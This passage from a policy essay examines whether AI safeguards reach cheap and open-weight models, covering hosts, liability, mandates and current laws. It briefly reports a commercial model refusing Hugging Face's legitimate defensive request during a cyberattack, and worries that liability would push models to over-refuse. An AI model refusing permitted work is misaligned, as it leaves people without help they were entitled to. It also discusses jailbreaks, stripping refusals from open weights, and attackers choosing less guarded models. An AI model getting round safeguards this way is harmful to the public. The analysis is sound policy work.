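These companies handle a lot of traffic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hosting company Fireworks alone processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. If the big hosts ran good classifiers, much of the everyday use of open models would have some protection.

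A host can install the same kinds of safeguards as a closed developer, and it can use a free classifier instead of building one. In August, Mistral released a small one called Shieldstral that checks text and images against rules written in ordinary language. Mistral says it performs as well as classifiers seven times its size. Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosts both open and closed models, offers filters called Guardrails, but customers choose whether to use them.

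Many hosts sell the same model, so someone whom one host blocks can use the identical model at another a few minutes later. Anthropic, by contrast, decides who may offer Claude, so someone it blocks can't get Claude from a company with weaker rules. A host that adds strict filters also risks losing legitimate customers whose requests it wrongly refuses, since they can switch hosts without any loss of quality. Hosts therefore have even less commercial reason than closed developers to pay for safeguards that protect people other than their customers.

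A developer could use its license to reduce this problem. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's license requires some businesses that sell access to the model to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could use these agreements to require every large host to run classifiers. This would not affect private copies, because the license exempts internal use and criminals would ignore it. GLM-5.3's MIT license gives Z.ai no such control over hosts.

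Safeguards added by companies that host the model are most useful against accidental harm and casual misuse, because a determined attacker can rent computing power and run the model without any filter.

### The case for publishing weights

Open weights allow a hospital or law firm to use a capable model without sending its records to an AI company. AISI mentions this benefit and adds that users can adapt the model to a particular task and pay only for computing. A provider can change or withdraw a closed model that businesses have built products on, but AISI points out that it can't do this to a model its customers have already downloaded.

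Outsiders can also examine an open model much more thoroughly. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 on its own servers without going through Z.ai, and some safety research, including part of AISI's, needs direct access to the weights. Test results for a downloaded copy stay valid for that copy, whereas the provider of a hosted model can change its safeguards after the test, as happened when Grok 4.7 began refusing fewer dangerous biology requests a few weeks after SecureBio first measured it.

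Open models also put pressure on prices. DeepSeek V4-Pro's price per task shows how much cheaper they can be, and a company that can switch to one doesn't have to accept whatever Anthropic or OpenAI charges.

The most disputed benefit of public weights is their use in defending against cyberattacks. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company asked a leading commercial model for help, but the model's safeguards caused it to refuse. Hugging Face used the open-weights model GLM-5.2 instead, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). In support of GLM-5.3, Z.ai says that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools, which a few closed companies would otherwise control.

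Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, but a hospital needs longer to change its own. The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos on this point, since the attacks worked after a fix existed but before users had it.

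Closed developers can also help defenders without publishing their models' weights. Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. If Hugging Face had already had such access, it might not have needed GLM-5.2. But someone has to choose which organizations get access, and a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program could easily be left out. Open weights serve those people better, but they also give attackers the same tool.

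How much open weights help attackers depends partly on what help they could get elsewhere. Given FAR.AI's low estimates for jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, attackers without an open model could still have used those closed models in July. But a closed model's weakness can be temporary, as Grok 4.7's much better security scores suggest.

### Why nobody can recall a model

A carmaker that discovers a dangerous fault can recall the cars and find their owners through registration records. Most owners want the free repair because the fault endangers them. Recalls can be slow and incomplete, but each repair makes one more car safe. The recall of Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode, covered about 67 million in the United States, and some cars still had the faulty parts years later.

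A developer that finds a fault in an open model can only publish a better version and ask people to switch. It has no list of everyone with a copy, and the people it worries about most are those who find the fault useful. Ordinary users will often switch because the new version is more capable. Old models may therefore drop out of ordinary use faster than old cars do, which would reduce accidental harm, such as bad medical advice, if the new models are safer. But someone planning an attack will keep whichever copy is most useful for it.

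Some dangers from a public model fade even though its weights remain available. Once users install a fix for a flaw in Firefox, attacks based on that flaw stop working on their computers. As stronger models help to find and repair flaws, an old model's hacking skills will also become less useful against up-to-date software. Biological dangers fade more slowly, because new vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute than software fixes. The case for caution before publishing weights is therefore stronger for models that could help with biological weapons than for models that are good only at hacking.

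A developer can't withdraw a model's weights once they are public, so it has to do its most important safety testing before release, and the tests should assume that users will remove the refusals. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it trained copies to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even these fell short of its High capability level.

Z.ai's two weeks of testing with security partners gave some defenders a head start, but two weeks is very little time to repair software that millions of people use. The four-to-seven-month gap between a closed model and its open equivalent is more useful, provided the closed developer lets defenders use its model during that time.

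## When does a safeguard need a mandate to reach cheap products?

A safeguard needs a mandate when its benefit to society exceeds its cost, but adding it would leave the company worse off. Among AI safeguards, the clearest examples are blocks on help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, especially at companies with little to lose in court. But a mandate that covers only some models achieves least for these safeguards, because an attacker can choose a model it doesn't cover.

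### A cost-benefit test

Three amounts determine whether a profit-seeking company will fit a safeguard voluntarily:

- c is the cost of fitting it, including any customers it annoys.
- b is the extra amount buyers will pay for it.
- l is the legal and reputational loss it spares the seller.

The company fits the safeguard if b + l is greater than c. Whether society should want it depends on B, its true benefit to buyers, and e, its external benefit. It is worth having if B + e is greater than c. A mandate therefore has a case when:

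b + l < c < B + e

For example, NHTSA's estimates for the 2024 US rule on automatic emergency braking (AEB) work out to a cost of $23 per vehicle and benefits of about $490. Pedestrians account for about two-thirds of the lives saved, so suppose $320 of the benefit is external and $170 goes to the buyer. Buyers can rarely tell a good AEB system from a mediocre one, so suppose they will pay only $10 more for a good one (b), and that fitting it saves the carmaker $5 in lawsuits and bad publicity (l). Then b + l is $15, which is less than the $23 cost, so carmakers won't fit the better system unless the law requires it. If a well-known crash rating raised b to $20, b + l would be $25 and they would fit it without a law.

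In this example, b is far below B because buyers can't see the difference. They may also underrate rare dangers. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) cites evidence that people often take precautions against a rare event only after it has happened to them. The average US household has a vehicle stolen about once in 170 years.

Cheap products fail the first half of the test more often than expensive ones. Buyers of cheap products have less money to spare, so b is lower, while c may be the same. But for a feature like AEB, e doesn't fall with the price of the car.

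For an AI example, suppose a cheap model answers 10 billion queries a year. A probe backed by a heavier classifier, at the $0.026 per thousand queries from the earlier illustration, would cost $260,000 a year. If it wrongly blocks 0.05% of queries and each wrong block loses the developer 10 cents of business, that adds $500,000. Suppose the classifier lowers the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, which is worth $10 million a year. Suppose too that there is a 50% chance that a court would make the developer pay for such a disaster, up to everything it owns.

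| | Developer with $1 billion | Developer with $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the classifier (c) | $760,000 | $760,000 |
| What buyers will pay for it (b) | $0 | $0 |
| Expected legal loss avoided (l) | $50,000 | $5 million |
| Benefit to buyers (B) | $0 | $0 |
| External benefit (e) | $10 million | $10 million |
| Does the developer fit it unasked? | No | Yes |

The two developers sell the same model with the same risk, but only the richer one has enough to lose that it would add the safeguard without a mandate. A mandate may therefore greatly change what small companies do without affecting the largest ones.

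Nobody knows how much a classifier lowers the chance of a disaster, but the conclusion holds for a wide range of guesses. At these costs, the classifier is worth having if it lowers the yearly chance by more than about 1 in 130,000. The small developer would add it voluntarily only if the reduction were more than about 1 in 660. If the reduction is between those two figures, there is a case for a mandate.

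### Who benefits from each AI safeguard

AI safeguards fall into three groups, depending on who gains most from them.

| Safeguard | Who gains most | What the test predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to prompt injection, and care with the user's data | The buyer | Spreads through the market if buyers can compare models |
| Protection of children and of people in crisis | The user, who may not be the buyer | Spreads where lawsuits and bad publicity are costly to the seller |
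| Blocks on help with biological weapons and cyberattacks | Everyone else | Doesn't spread unless the seller has some reason other than sales |

The first prediction looked doubtful for a while. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) compares the prompt injection results that developers published for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. Attackers' success rate fell only slightly, and with ten tries they still succeeded about half the time. Buyers should want this safeguard, so the market should have produced a larger drop.

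This may be partly because few customers had yet given an AI agent access to anything valuable. Developers also didn't know how to solve the problem, and a mandate couldn't have supplied a solution. Progress has since been much faster, even on cheap models. Haiku 5.5 resists prompt injection far better than Haiku 4.5 did a year earlier. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was much better at resisting prompt injection than at refusing sensitive requests, as one would expect if developers put more work into what their users want.

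Where cheap models still do worse, as Luna does at protecting users' data, the cause seems to be lower skill rather than a missing safeguard. For these models, published test results would probably do more good than a law. This argument has a weakness, because a hijacked agent can also harm people other than its owner, for example by sending malicious messages to everyone in an address book.

The evidence on children and people in crisis is mixed, as the test predicts. Hardly anyone chooses a chatbot for how it would respond to suicidal thoughts, so b is low. But when something goes wrong, the victim can be identified, the chat logs preserve the conversation and the family can sue. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes a series of such suits. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market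 over the objections of some of its safety researchers. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases about harm to teenagers.

These suits give large developers good reason to protect users of their cheap models too, because a family can sue over a free chatbot as easily as over an expensive one. Luna scored slightly better than the flagship Sol in long conversations about self-harm. The makers of AI toys have done worse. Parents can't tell from the box how a toy will talk to a child, and a small toymaker has few assets to pay damages with. The case for a mandate is therefore stronger for children's products built on AI models than for the big developers' own chatbots.

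### Why misuse blocks spread without demand from buyers

The third prediction seems to have failed at two companies. Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's Luna both have blocks on biological misuse, although customers gain nothing from the blocks. Company policy, liability and expected regulation could each explain this.

Company policy is the most direct explanation, since both companies added the blocks when their cheap models crossed a capability threshold. But that doesn't explain why a company would choose to adopt such a policy and then keep to it.

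Liability could produce the same pattern, since a more capable model exposes its developer to larger claims. US negligence law already applies to AI developers, as it does to anyone whose activities create a foreseeable risk of injury. But the suits Ramakrishnan discusses mostly concern suicides and killings that followed conversations with chatbots, so developers have had to guess how a court would rule in a case involving weapons.

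Companies also act early when they expect a rule. For example, the engine immobilizer, which stops a car from starting without its own key, first appeared around 1990, mainly on premium cars. In November 1995 the European Union adopted a rule requiring it on all new cars from October 1998, and many manufacturers had begun changing their cars before the rule was final. Van Ours and Vollaard estimate that the share of new Dutch cars with an immobilizer rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. AI developers may likewise have wanted to be ready for regulation, or to show that it was unnecessary.

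None of the outside pressures can explain the differences between developers. Google and xAI face the same American courts as Anthropic and OpenAI, and much the same prospect of regulation, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for Google's and xAI's flagship models in July 2026. So the companies that moved first probably did so partly because their leaders cared about the external benefit, or because safety mattered more to their reputation. The simple test leaves out leaders' concern for the external benefit. A government can't count on every competitor to share that concern, and the need for a mandate depends on the least willing seller.

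### When attackers choose the least protected model

Fitting good brakes to 90% of cars gives about 90% of the possible benefit, but blocking misuse on 90% of AI models may give much less, because an attacker can look for one of the other 10%.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, 90% of AI use is on models that always block such requests, and the other 10% is on models that never do. How many of them get help depends on what they do after a refusal.

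| Assumption | Reduction in harm |
|---|---|
| Everyone tries one model, chosen in proportion to its use, and gives up if it refuses | 90% |
| 60 people give up, but 40 keep trying until a model helps | 54% |
| The same, but the unprotected models are only half as useful | 77% |
| The same, but each of the 40 would do ten times as much harm as each of the 60 | 56% |

In the second row, six of the 60 casual attackers happen to choose an unprotected model and all 40 persistent ones find one, so 46 attackers get help. The third row allows for the objection that unprotected models are often weaker. The fourth allows for the possibility that persistent attackers are also more dangerous. In that case, protecting the final 10% of models prevents 44% of the harm that full coverage would prevent.

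The external benefit of protecting one model depends on whether the others are protected. If ten models are equally useful and every attacker is persistent, there is no benefit until the tenth model is protected. Each developer can truthfully say that its own classifier would make no difference while its rivals have none. A rule that binds all developers at once removes this excuse.

Car theft is a better comparison than car crashes because thieves choose their targets, as people who misuse AI do. When new cars got immobilizers, thieves turned to older ones. Van Ours and Vollaard compared Dutch theft rates for 24 models before and after the immobilizer became standard. It cut the theft risk for cars that had it by 72%, while the risk for older cars without it rose by about 26%, though the second estimate is imprecise. *The engine immobiliser*, the later published version, puts the reduction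 at 40% after accounting for this shift. Immobilizers were still a bargain at about 1,700 euros per theft prevented, since each cost 50 euros and one theft was averted for every 34 cars.

Theft shifted similarly between brands in the United States, which has never required immobilizers. According to IIHS's *Hyundais, Kias are easy targets amid boom in vehicle thefts* (2022), the devices were standard on 96% of other makers' models in 2015 but on only 26% of Hyundai and Kia models. Videos showing how to steal these low-priced cars spread on social media in 2021. In Wisconsin, insurers' losses from Hyundai and Kia thefts rose to more than 30 times their 2019 level.

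Canada began requiring immobilizers on new vehicles in September 2007. About 80% of new vehicles already had one when the government announced the rule, according to Transport Canada's *Anti-Theft Immobilizing Systems to Become Mandatory for New Cars* (2005). But none of the ten vehicles on a 2006 list of Canada's most stolen had an approved immobilizer, according to Autos.ca's *Anti-theft immobilizers to become mandatory on new cars, September 1st* (2007). In CTV News' *Kia and Hyundai vehicles in Canada not affected by U.S. theft issue*, Kia credits the rule with sparing its Canadian cars from the American theft wave. The mandate put immobilizers on cheap models that Kia and Hyundai sold without them in the United States, where the law allowed it.

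### How persistent are the attackers?

Evidence on immobilizers also supports the objection that many offenders give up. *Reducing criminal opportunity* (Morgan, Shaw and colleagues, 2016), a British government study, compared seven countries. Recorded vehicle thefts fell by 34% to 46% in the five years after about half of a country's vehicles had immobilizers, even though many cars were still unprotected. Crime was falling for other reasons too, and the study tentatively attributes between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle thefts in England and Wales to immobilizers. Farrell and Brown (2015) found that better car security was followed by an especially large drop in adolescent crime, which suggests that novices were the easiest to deter.

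AI misuse may be harder to deter in this way, because any number of attackers can use the same unprotected model at once, from anywhere in the world, and trying another chatbot takes a minute. A car thief has to find an unprotected car nearby, and only one thief can take it.

People sometimes take a refused request elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later had it edit status reports, which suggested the campaign had gone ahead without it. The wider effort employed hundreds of people and used AI models that ran on the operators' own machines.

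Low skill doesn't make an attacker harmless, either. Someone who can't write an attack may still be patient enough to try several models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes individuals who kept up hacking campaigns against several victims, which would have taken a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic concluded from an earlier study of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse that high-risk users now differed from low-risk ones in how they organized the work rather than in technical skill.

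Anthropic found that the hackers in its 2026 cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but not the more heavily guarded Fable or Mythos. This fits the idea that attackers settle for a weaker model with lighter safeguards. But they may also have avoided Fable because it costs more, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected.

Blocks can still help when attackers keep looking for a weaker model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes this search as a race in which an attacker may find a weak model, give up, or attract the attention of security staff. Each refusal gives a hosted provider another chance to spot a suspicious account. But some attackers respond with worse crimes. Morgan and colleagues found that some determined car thieves turned to burglary and robbery to get the keys. Hackers in Anthropic's cases stole companies' API keys, and one used a stolen key for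 about three weeks to attack other organizations.

### Liability as a substitute

A legislature could make developers pay for the harm their models cause, instead of telling them which safeguards to fit. This raises l in the test. A company that expected to pay for all the harm it caused would compare a safeguard's full benefit with its cost. It would also often know better than a regulator how to reduce the risk.

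The main problem is that a company can't pay more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets faces a possible $200 billion disaster and can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns below follow from these figures, assuming the company has to pay for any disaster until its money runs out.

| Safety spending | Chance of disaster | Spending plus the company's expected loss | Spending plus society's expected loss |
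|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The $200 million program would be best for society, but the company does best by spending $10 million. Bankruptcy limits the company's loss, so most of the benefit from further spending would go to other people.

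This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, partly because careful companies can then escape bankruptcy. If courts treated the $50 million program as reasonable care, a company that adopted it would spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is better than an expected $60 million. But if courts demanded the $200 million program, the company would still do better to spend $10 million and risk liability. Negligence improves the incentive in this example, but not enough to get the best result.

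Gabriel Weil, another law professor, argues for strict liability because some AI failures may be impossible to predict or prevent, so a victim couldn't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be negligent. He also worries that strict liability would make developers block too much. If a piece of code has many honest uses and a few criminal ones, the developer would pay for the crimes but receive little of the wider benefit, so it would have reason to refuse everyone who asks for it.

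Liability can also discourage a developer from investigating its own product, because the results may help people who sue it. This drawback is especially serious in AI, where the companies hold most of the expertise and evidence. Because of this and the insolvency problem, Ramakrishnan concludes that liability can't be the main protection against the worst risks and that governments need rules that apply before harm happens.

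Courts can still help good practice spread. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a US court found a tugboat owner at fault for not carrying a working radio. Most tugs didn't carry one, but a radio cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court could reason the same way about a developer that left a cheap, well-known classifier off a dangerous model. Voluntary standards may therefore have some legal force before any legislature adopts them.

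Ramakrishnan suggests a law that would make this more predictable. If a developer caused a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, and the precaution would probably have prevented it, the developer would face extra penalties and its directors could be personally liable. Such a law would need evidence like FAR.AI's finding that competitors already had a defense for every weakness it identified. Holding directors liable also partly addresses the insolvency problem, because they can lose their own money even if the company has none left.

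Kierans and colleagues propose a reward instead, based on a 1957 US law that caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. AI developers that passed a federal safety certification would get a similar cap. The cap could attract companies that fear ruinous lawsuits, but a company that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses has less reason to seek certification. A weak certification would be worse than none, because it would lower l without lowering the risk.

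### Ratings, purchasing rules and promises

Ratings raise b by showing buyers what they are getting. They suit prompt injection resistance, where B is large and the difference between models is hard to see. They do much less for a biology classifier, where B is close to zero.

A purchasing rule can get around this, because a government buys on behalf of the public and has reason to care about external benefits. If it bought only from developers whose models all met a minimum standard, a company might improve its cheap models to keep a contract for its expensive ones. The rule wouldn't affect a developer that doesn't want government business or someone who downloads a free model.

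Voluntary commitments are quicker to arrange than laws and can work well when a few companies control the market, as the carmakers' promise on AEB did. But the companies choose the standard, and those least interested in safety can stay out. A carmaker that doesn't commit to AEB leaves its own customers and the people around them less safe, while a single AI developer that doesn't commit to misuse blocks can undo much of the protection that other developers' blocks provide.

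### The cost of acting too early

A premature rule can make companies adopt an expensive design just before it becomes obsolete. A law requiring Anthropic's early 2025 classifiers on every model would have made cheap models more expensive, and might have slowed the switch to the far cheaper and more secure design that came a year later.

Early rules can also favor large companies. A rule that required every developer to spend $5 million on testing would be trivial for the maker of a flagship model but could keep a small competitor out of the market. If regulators set the standard before classifiers can tell honest research from dangerous research, models will refuse legitimate requests from biologists and security staff. Hugging Face ran into such a refusal when it asked a commercial model to help it respond to a cyberattack.

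Some of these costs fall if the rule specifies a result rather than a device and covers only models above a set level of dangerous ability. It could require a model to withstand a changing set of known jailbreaks while still answering most legitimate questions. The developer could then replace a compute-heavy classifier with a probe. A changing test also suits safeguards that people are trying to defeat. Thieves took about ten years to find a practical way of disabling immobilizers, according to Van Ours and Vollaard, whereas testers often find jailbreaks within hours.

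Delaying a mandate does less harm with hosted models than it did with cars. Hyundai and Kia began offering a software fix for their easily stolen cars in February 2023. By mid-July 2024 it had reached about 60% of eligible vehicles, according to the manufacturers' figures in IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024). Owners had to bring in each car. A provider can add a classifier to a hosted model for all its users at once, so even a late rule can take full effect on its first day. But a late rule can't undo earlier harm, and every open-weight model published before it stays available.

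The cost of checking queries is also falling while cheap models become more capable, so c is shrinking as e grows. A mandate that would have failed the test for Haiku 4.5 could easily pass it for a model sold at the same price a year later.

### A rule needs someone to enforce it against

Canada could enforce its immobilizer rule because every new car has a manufacturer or importer that the government can penalize for selling it without the device. A hosted AI model also has an identifiable seller, which controls the computers the model runs on. A regulator can test the model as an ordinary customer would, fine the provider, and perhaps block a foreign provider that ignores the fine.

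The person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals isn't selling anything. A law could ban removing them, but someone planning a biological attack is unlikely to be deterred by a lesser offense. The developer is easier to regulate, but only before release, and only if it is based in the country or wants to do business there. Large hosting companies can still be regulated after release, and requiring them to run classifiers would cover most people who can't afford the hardware for the biggest models.

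If a capable foreign model remains freely available without safeguards, a domestic mandate costs domestic developers just as much but achieves less. The mandate would still stop casual attackers and protect users from accidental harm. Whether that is enough depends on how persistent the dangerous attackers are and how much worse the foreign model is than the domestic ones.

For open-weight models, a mandate makes the most sense for safeguards that users can't easily remove. Requiring refusal training would add little protection against someone willing to spend $200 to strip it out. Regulators could instead require developers to filter dangerous biology information out of the training data. That rule would apply to a known company before release, and the protection would be much harder to undo.

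## Do today's AI laws reach cheap and open models?

The AI laws in force in December 2026 reach cheap models mainly when someone uses them in a regulated product. Laws aimed at dangerous abilities cover models based on training compute and developers based on revenue, so they exclude most small models and may exclude some large open ones. The EU requires safeguards on the models it considers riskiest. California mostly requires disclosure, as New York will from January 2027. China requires every public chatbot, regardless of price, to refuse certain questions, but these are mostly about politics and other sensitive content.

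### The European Union

The EU AI Act has one set of rules for general-purpose models and another for the products that companies build with them. The European Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train. Its provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, none of which requires safeguards in the model itself.

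Above 10²⁵ operations, a threshold a hundred times higher, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and imposes stricter duties. The provider must attack its own model to find weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. This requires it to fit safeguards, but it can choose which ones. One way to comply is to follow a voluntary Code of Practice, which suggests measures such as filtering training data, refusal training and classifiers. Under the Code, these measures should withstand jailbreaks and further training, given how the company releases the model. A developer that signs the Code and publishes its weights therefore can't rely on a classifier that runs only on its own website.

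Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Open-weight models get a partial exemption. Their providers can skip the documentation but still need the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption applies only if the model has a genuinely open license and doesn't pose systemic risk. GLM-5.3's MIT license should qualify. Kimi K3's license probably doesn't, because it requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

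The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as a systemic risk. It can consider test results, the number of users and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access. This power is the Act's most promising way to cover cheap models, which may well have more users than flagships, but the Commission has to justify each designation. A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt from the stricter duties.

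Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only after using more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This exempts both a hospital that adapts a model to its own records and people who remove a model's refusals. A standard estimate of training compute is six times the parameters times the training tokens, so retraining all 320 billion parameters of GLM-5.3 on 300 million tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. If the original took 10²⁵ operations, the modifier could repeat this retraining more than 5,000 times before reaching the limit.

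### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Before releasing one, a developer must publish a report on it. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law makes no exception for open-weight models.

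The state doesn't specify any safeguard. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. Companies must follow their own frameworks, so those that promise less have fewer obligations. If a company's framework promises classifiers on dangerous frontier models, leaving them off could bring a penalty of up to $1 million, enforced by the Attorney General.

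An earlier version of the bill was stricter. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill's backers responded to objections by dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and by raising the revenue threshold. The bill still requires frontier developers of any size to report a safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million, so it could have applied directly to a company's cheaper tier. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, though New York gives developers only 72 hours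 to report an incident. Illinois has passed a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the three states' focus on transparency as the right start for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### China

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have no compute threshold and apply to anyone who offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for what their services generate, and must stop illegal content and act against users who break the law. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment before launch.

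A technical standard used in these assessments requires a model to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample it should answer. This is closer to the braking test in the US rule for cars than anything in the EU's or California's rules. But the standard's list of 31 risks deals mostly with political content, discrimination, business misconduct and personal rights, and has no separate entry for biological weapons. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) likewise found that China's rules apply to both open and closed models but put less emphasis on the dangers particular to advanced AI.

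These duties apply to the service, not the model file. A company that runs GLM-5.3 as a chatbot for the Chinese public has to meet them. Someone who downloads it in Canada doesn't, and neither does a Chinese laboratory that uses it only for research.

| Product | EU AI Act | California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | China's Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted flagship | Safeguards, if over 10²⁵ operations | Disclosure, plus following the company's own framework, if over 10²⁶ | Refusals and content controls, if offered to the public in China |
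| Hosted cheaper tier | The same if over 10²⁵; otherwise documentation | Nothing for the model itself if under 10²⁶ | The same as for a flagship |
| Large open-weight model | Safeguards if over 10²⁵; otherwise a copyright policy and training summary | The same as for a flagship if over 10²⁶, but lighter if the developer's revenue is $500 million or less | Duties only for whoever runs it as a public service |
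| Small open-weight model | Copyright policy and training summary | Nothing | Duties only for whoever runs it as a public service |

In the EU column, the Commission can move any model into the stricter group by designating it.

### Why lawmakers count operations

Training compute is easy to check. A developer knows roughly how much it will use before training begins, and an inspector can compare the figure with chip rentals and electricity bills. Tests for dangerous abilities come later, cost more and give results that are easier to dispute.

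A high threshold also spares small developers. Suppose a rented chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $140 million, so a university laboratory would not cross California's threshold by accident. Reaching 10²⁵ would cost about $14 million. Regulators also could not test every model, since Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in 2025.

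The California Legislature knew that its threshold might need to change. *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need further legislation.

### What the thresholds miss

This may already have happened. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that this figure includes the later stages of training, which SB 53 also counts. Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall below the threshold in California's definition of a frontier model. Vladimir Nesov, replying to the post, guesses that Fable and Mythos exceed it, and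 probably Opus 5.5 too.

Haiku 5.5 is Anthropic's small model, so its training compute is very likely below SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, even though the model is over Anthropic's own first threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If so, SB 53 wouldn't require Anthropic to publish a report on the model or equip it with the classifiers it has now, and those safeguards would depend on company policy.

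The EU's lower threshold covers more models, but it can rank them oddly. The table applies the standard estimate to four open-weight models, using figures from their developers' technical reports. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the estimate counts only those parameters.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|
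| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3 4B (2025) | 4 billion | 36 trillion | 8.6 × 10²³ |

Llama 3.1's training used an estimated nearly four times the EU threshold for computing. GLM-5, the predecessor of GLM-5.2, is a far better model, but its training used about a third less than the threshold and less than a fifth as much as Llama 3.1's. These estimates leave out later training, which could narrow the gap.

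For *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six tests of reasoning, knowledge and following instructions. The model size needed for an average score of 35% fell about tenfold in a year. The best model scored only 52%, so this finding is about middling ability, and Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models to the tests.

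Training compute depends on both a model's size and the amount of text it trains on. A model a tenth the size takes a tenth of the compute if it trains on the same number of tokens, but the fall is only about 3.3-fold if it trains on three times as many. Small models often train on a lot of text, as Qwen3 4B did, so Puri's result probably overstates how fast the thresholds are going out of date. Even at the slower rate, the compute needed for an ability that took 10²⁶ operations would drop below 10²⁵ in about two years.

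Puri also estimated the computing needed to *run* harmful campaigns with models under 30 billion parameters. Puri broke past cases of disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into steps, then measured the work each step would take on a data-center chip. Ten older chips, costing thousands of dollars in total second-hand, could handle every campaign. It is less certain that models that small would do the job well, though in one experiment Puri cites, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than people.

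Lowering the limits is a poor solution. Puri ran the same measurements on ordinary work, including protein research, spam detection and transcribing customer service calls. Each job needed more computing than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop those campaigns would also stop the ordinary work. Puri is discussing limits on chip access, but lowering a training threshold would have a similar drawback, because it would cover many harmless models along with a few dangerous ones.

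A threshold could instead measure what training achieves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A developer that found a more efficient method would still reach the limit. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but pointed out that the measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A small model with a lot of that training could be dangerous but look harmless by this measure.

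It would be better for a law to use compute only to help decide which models need testing for dangerous abilities, alongside user numbers and public test scores. The law could then require safeguards based on the test results. Anthropic's policy already ties safeguards to ability in this way. The EU could partly adopt this approach by designating models more often, which it already has the power to do.

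### Rules that follow the use

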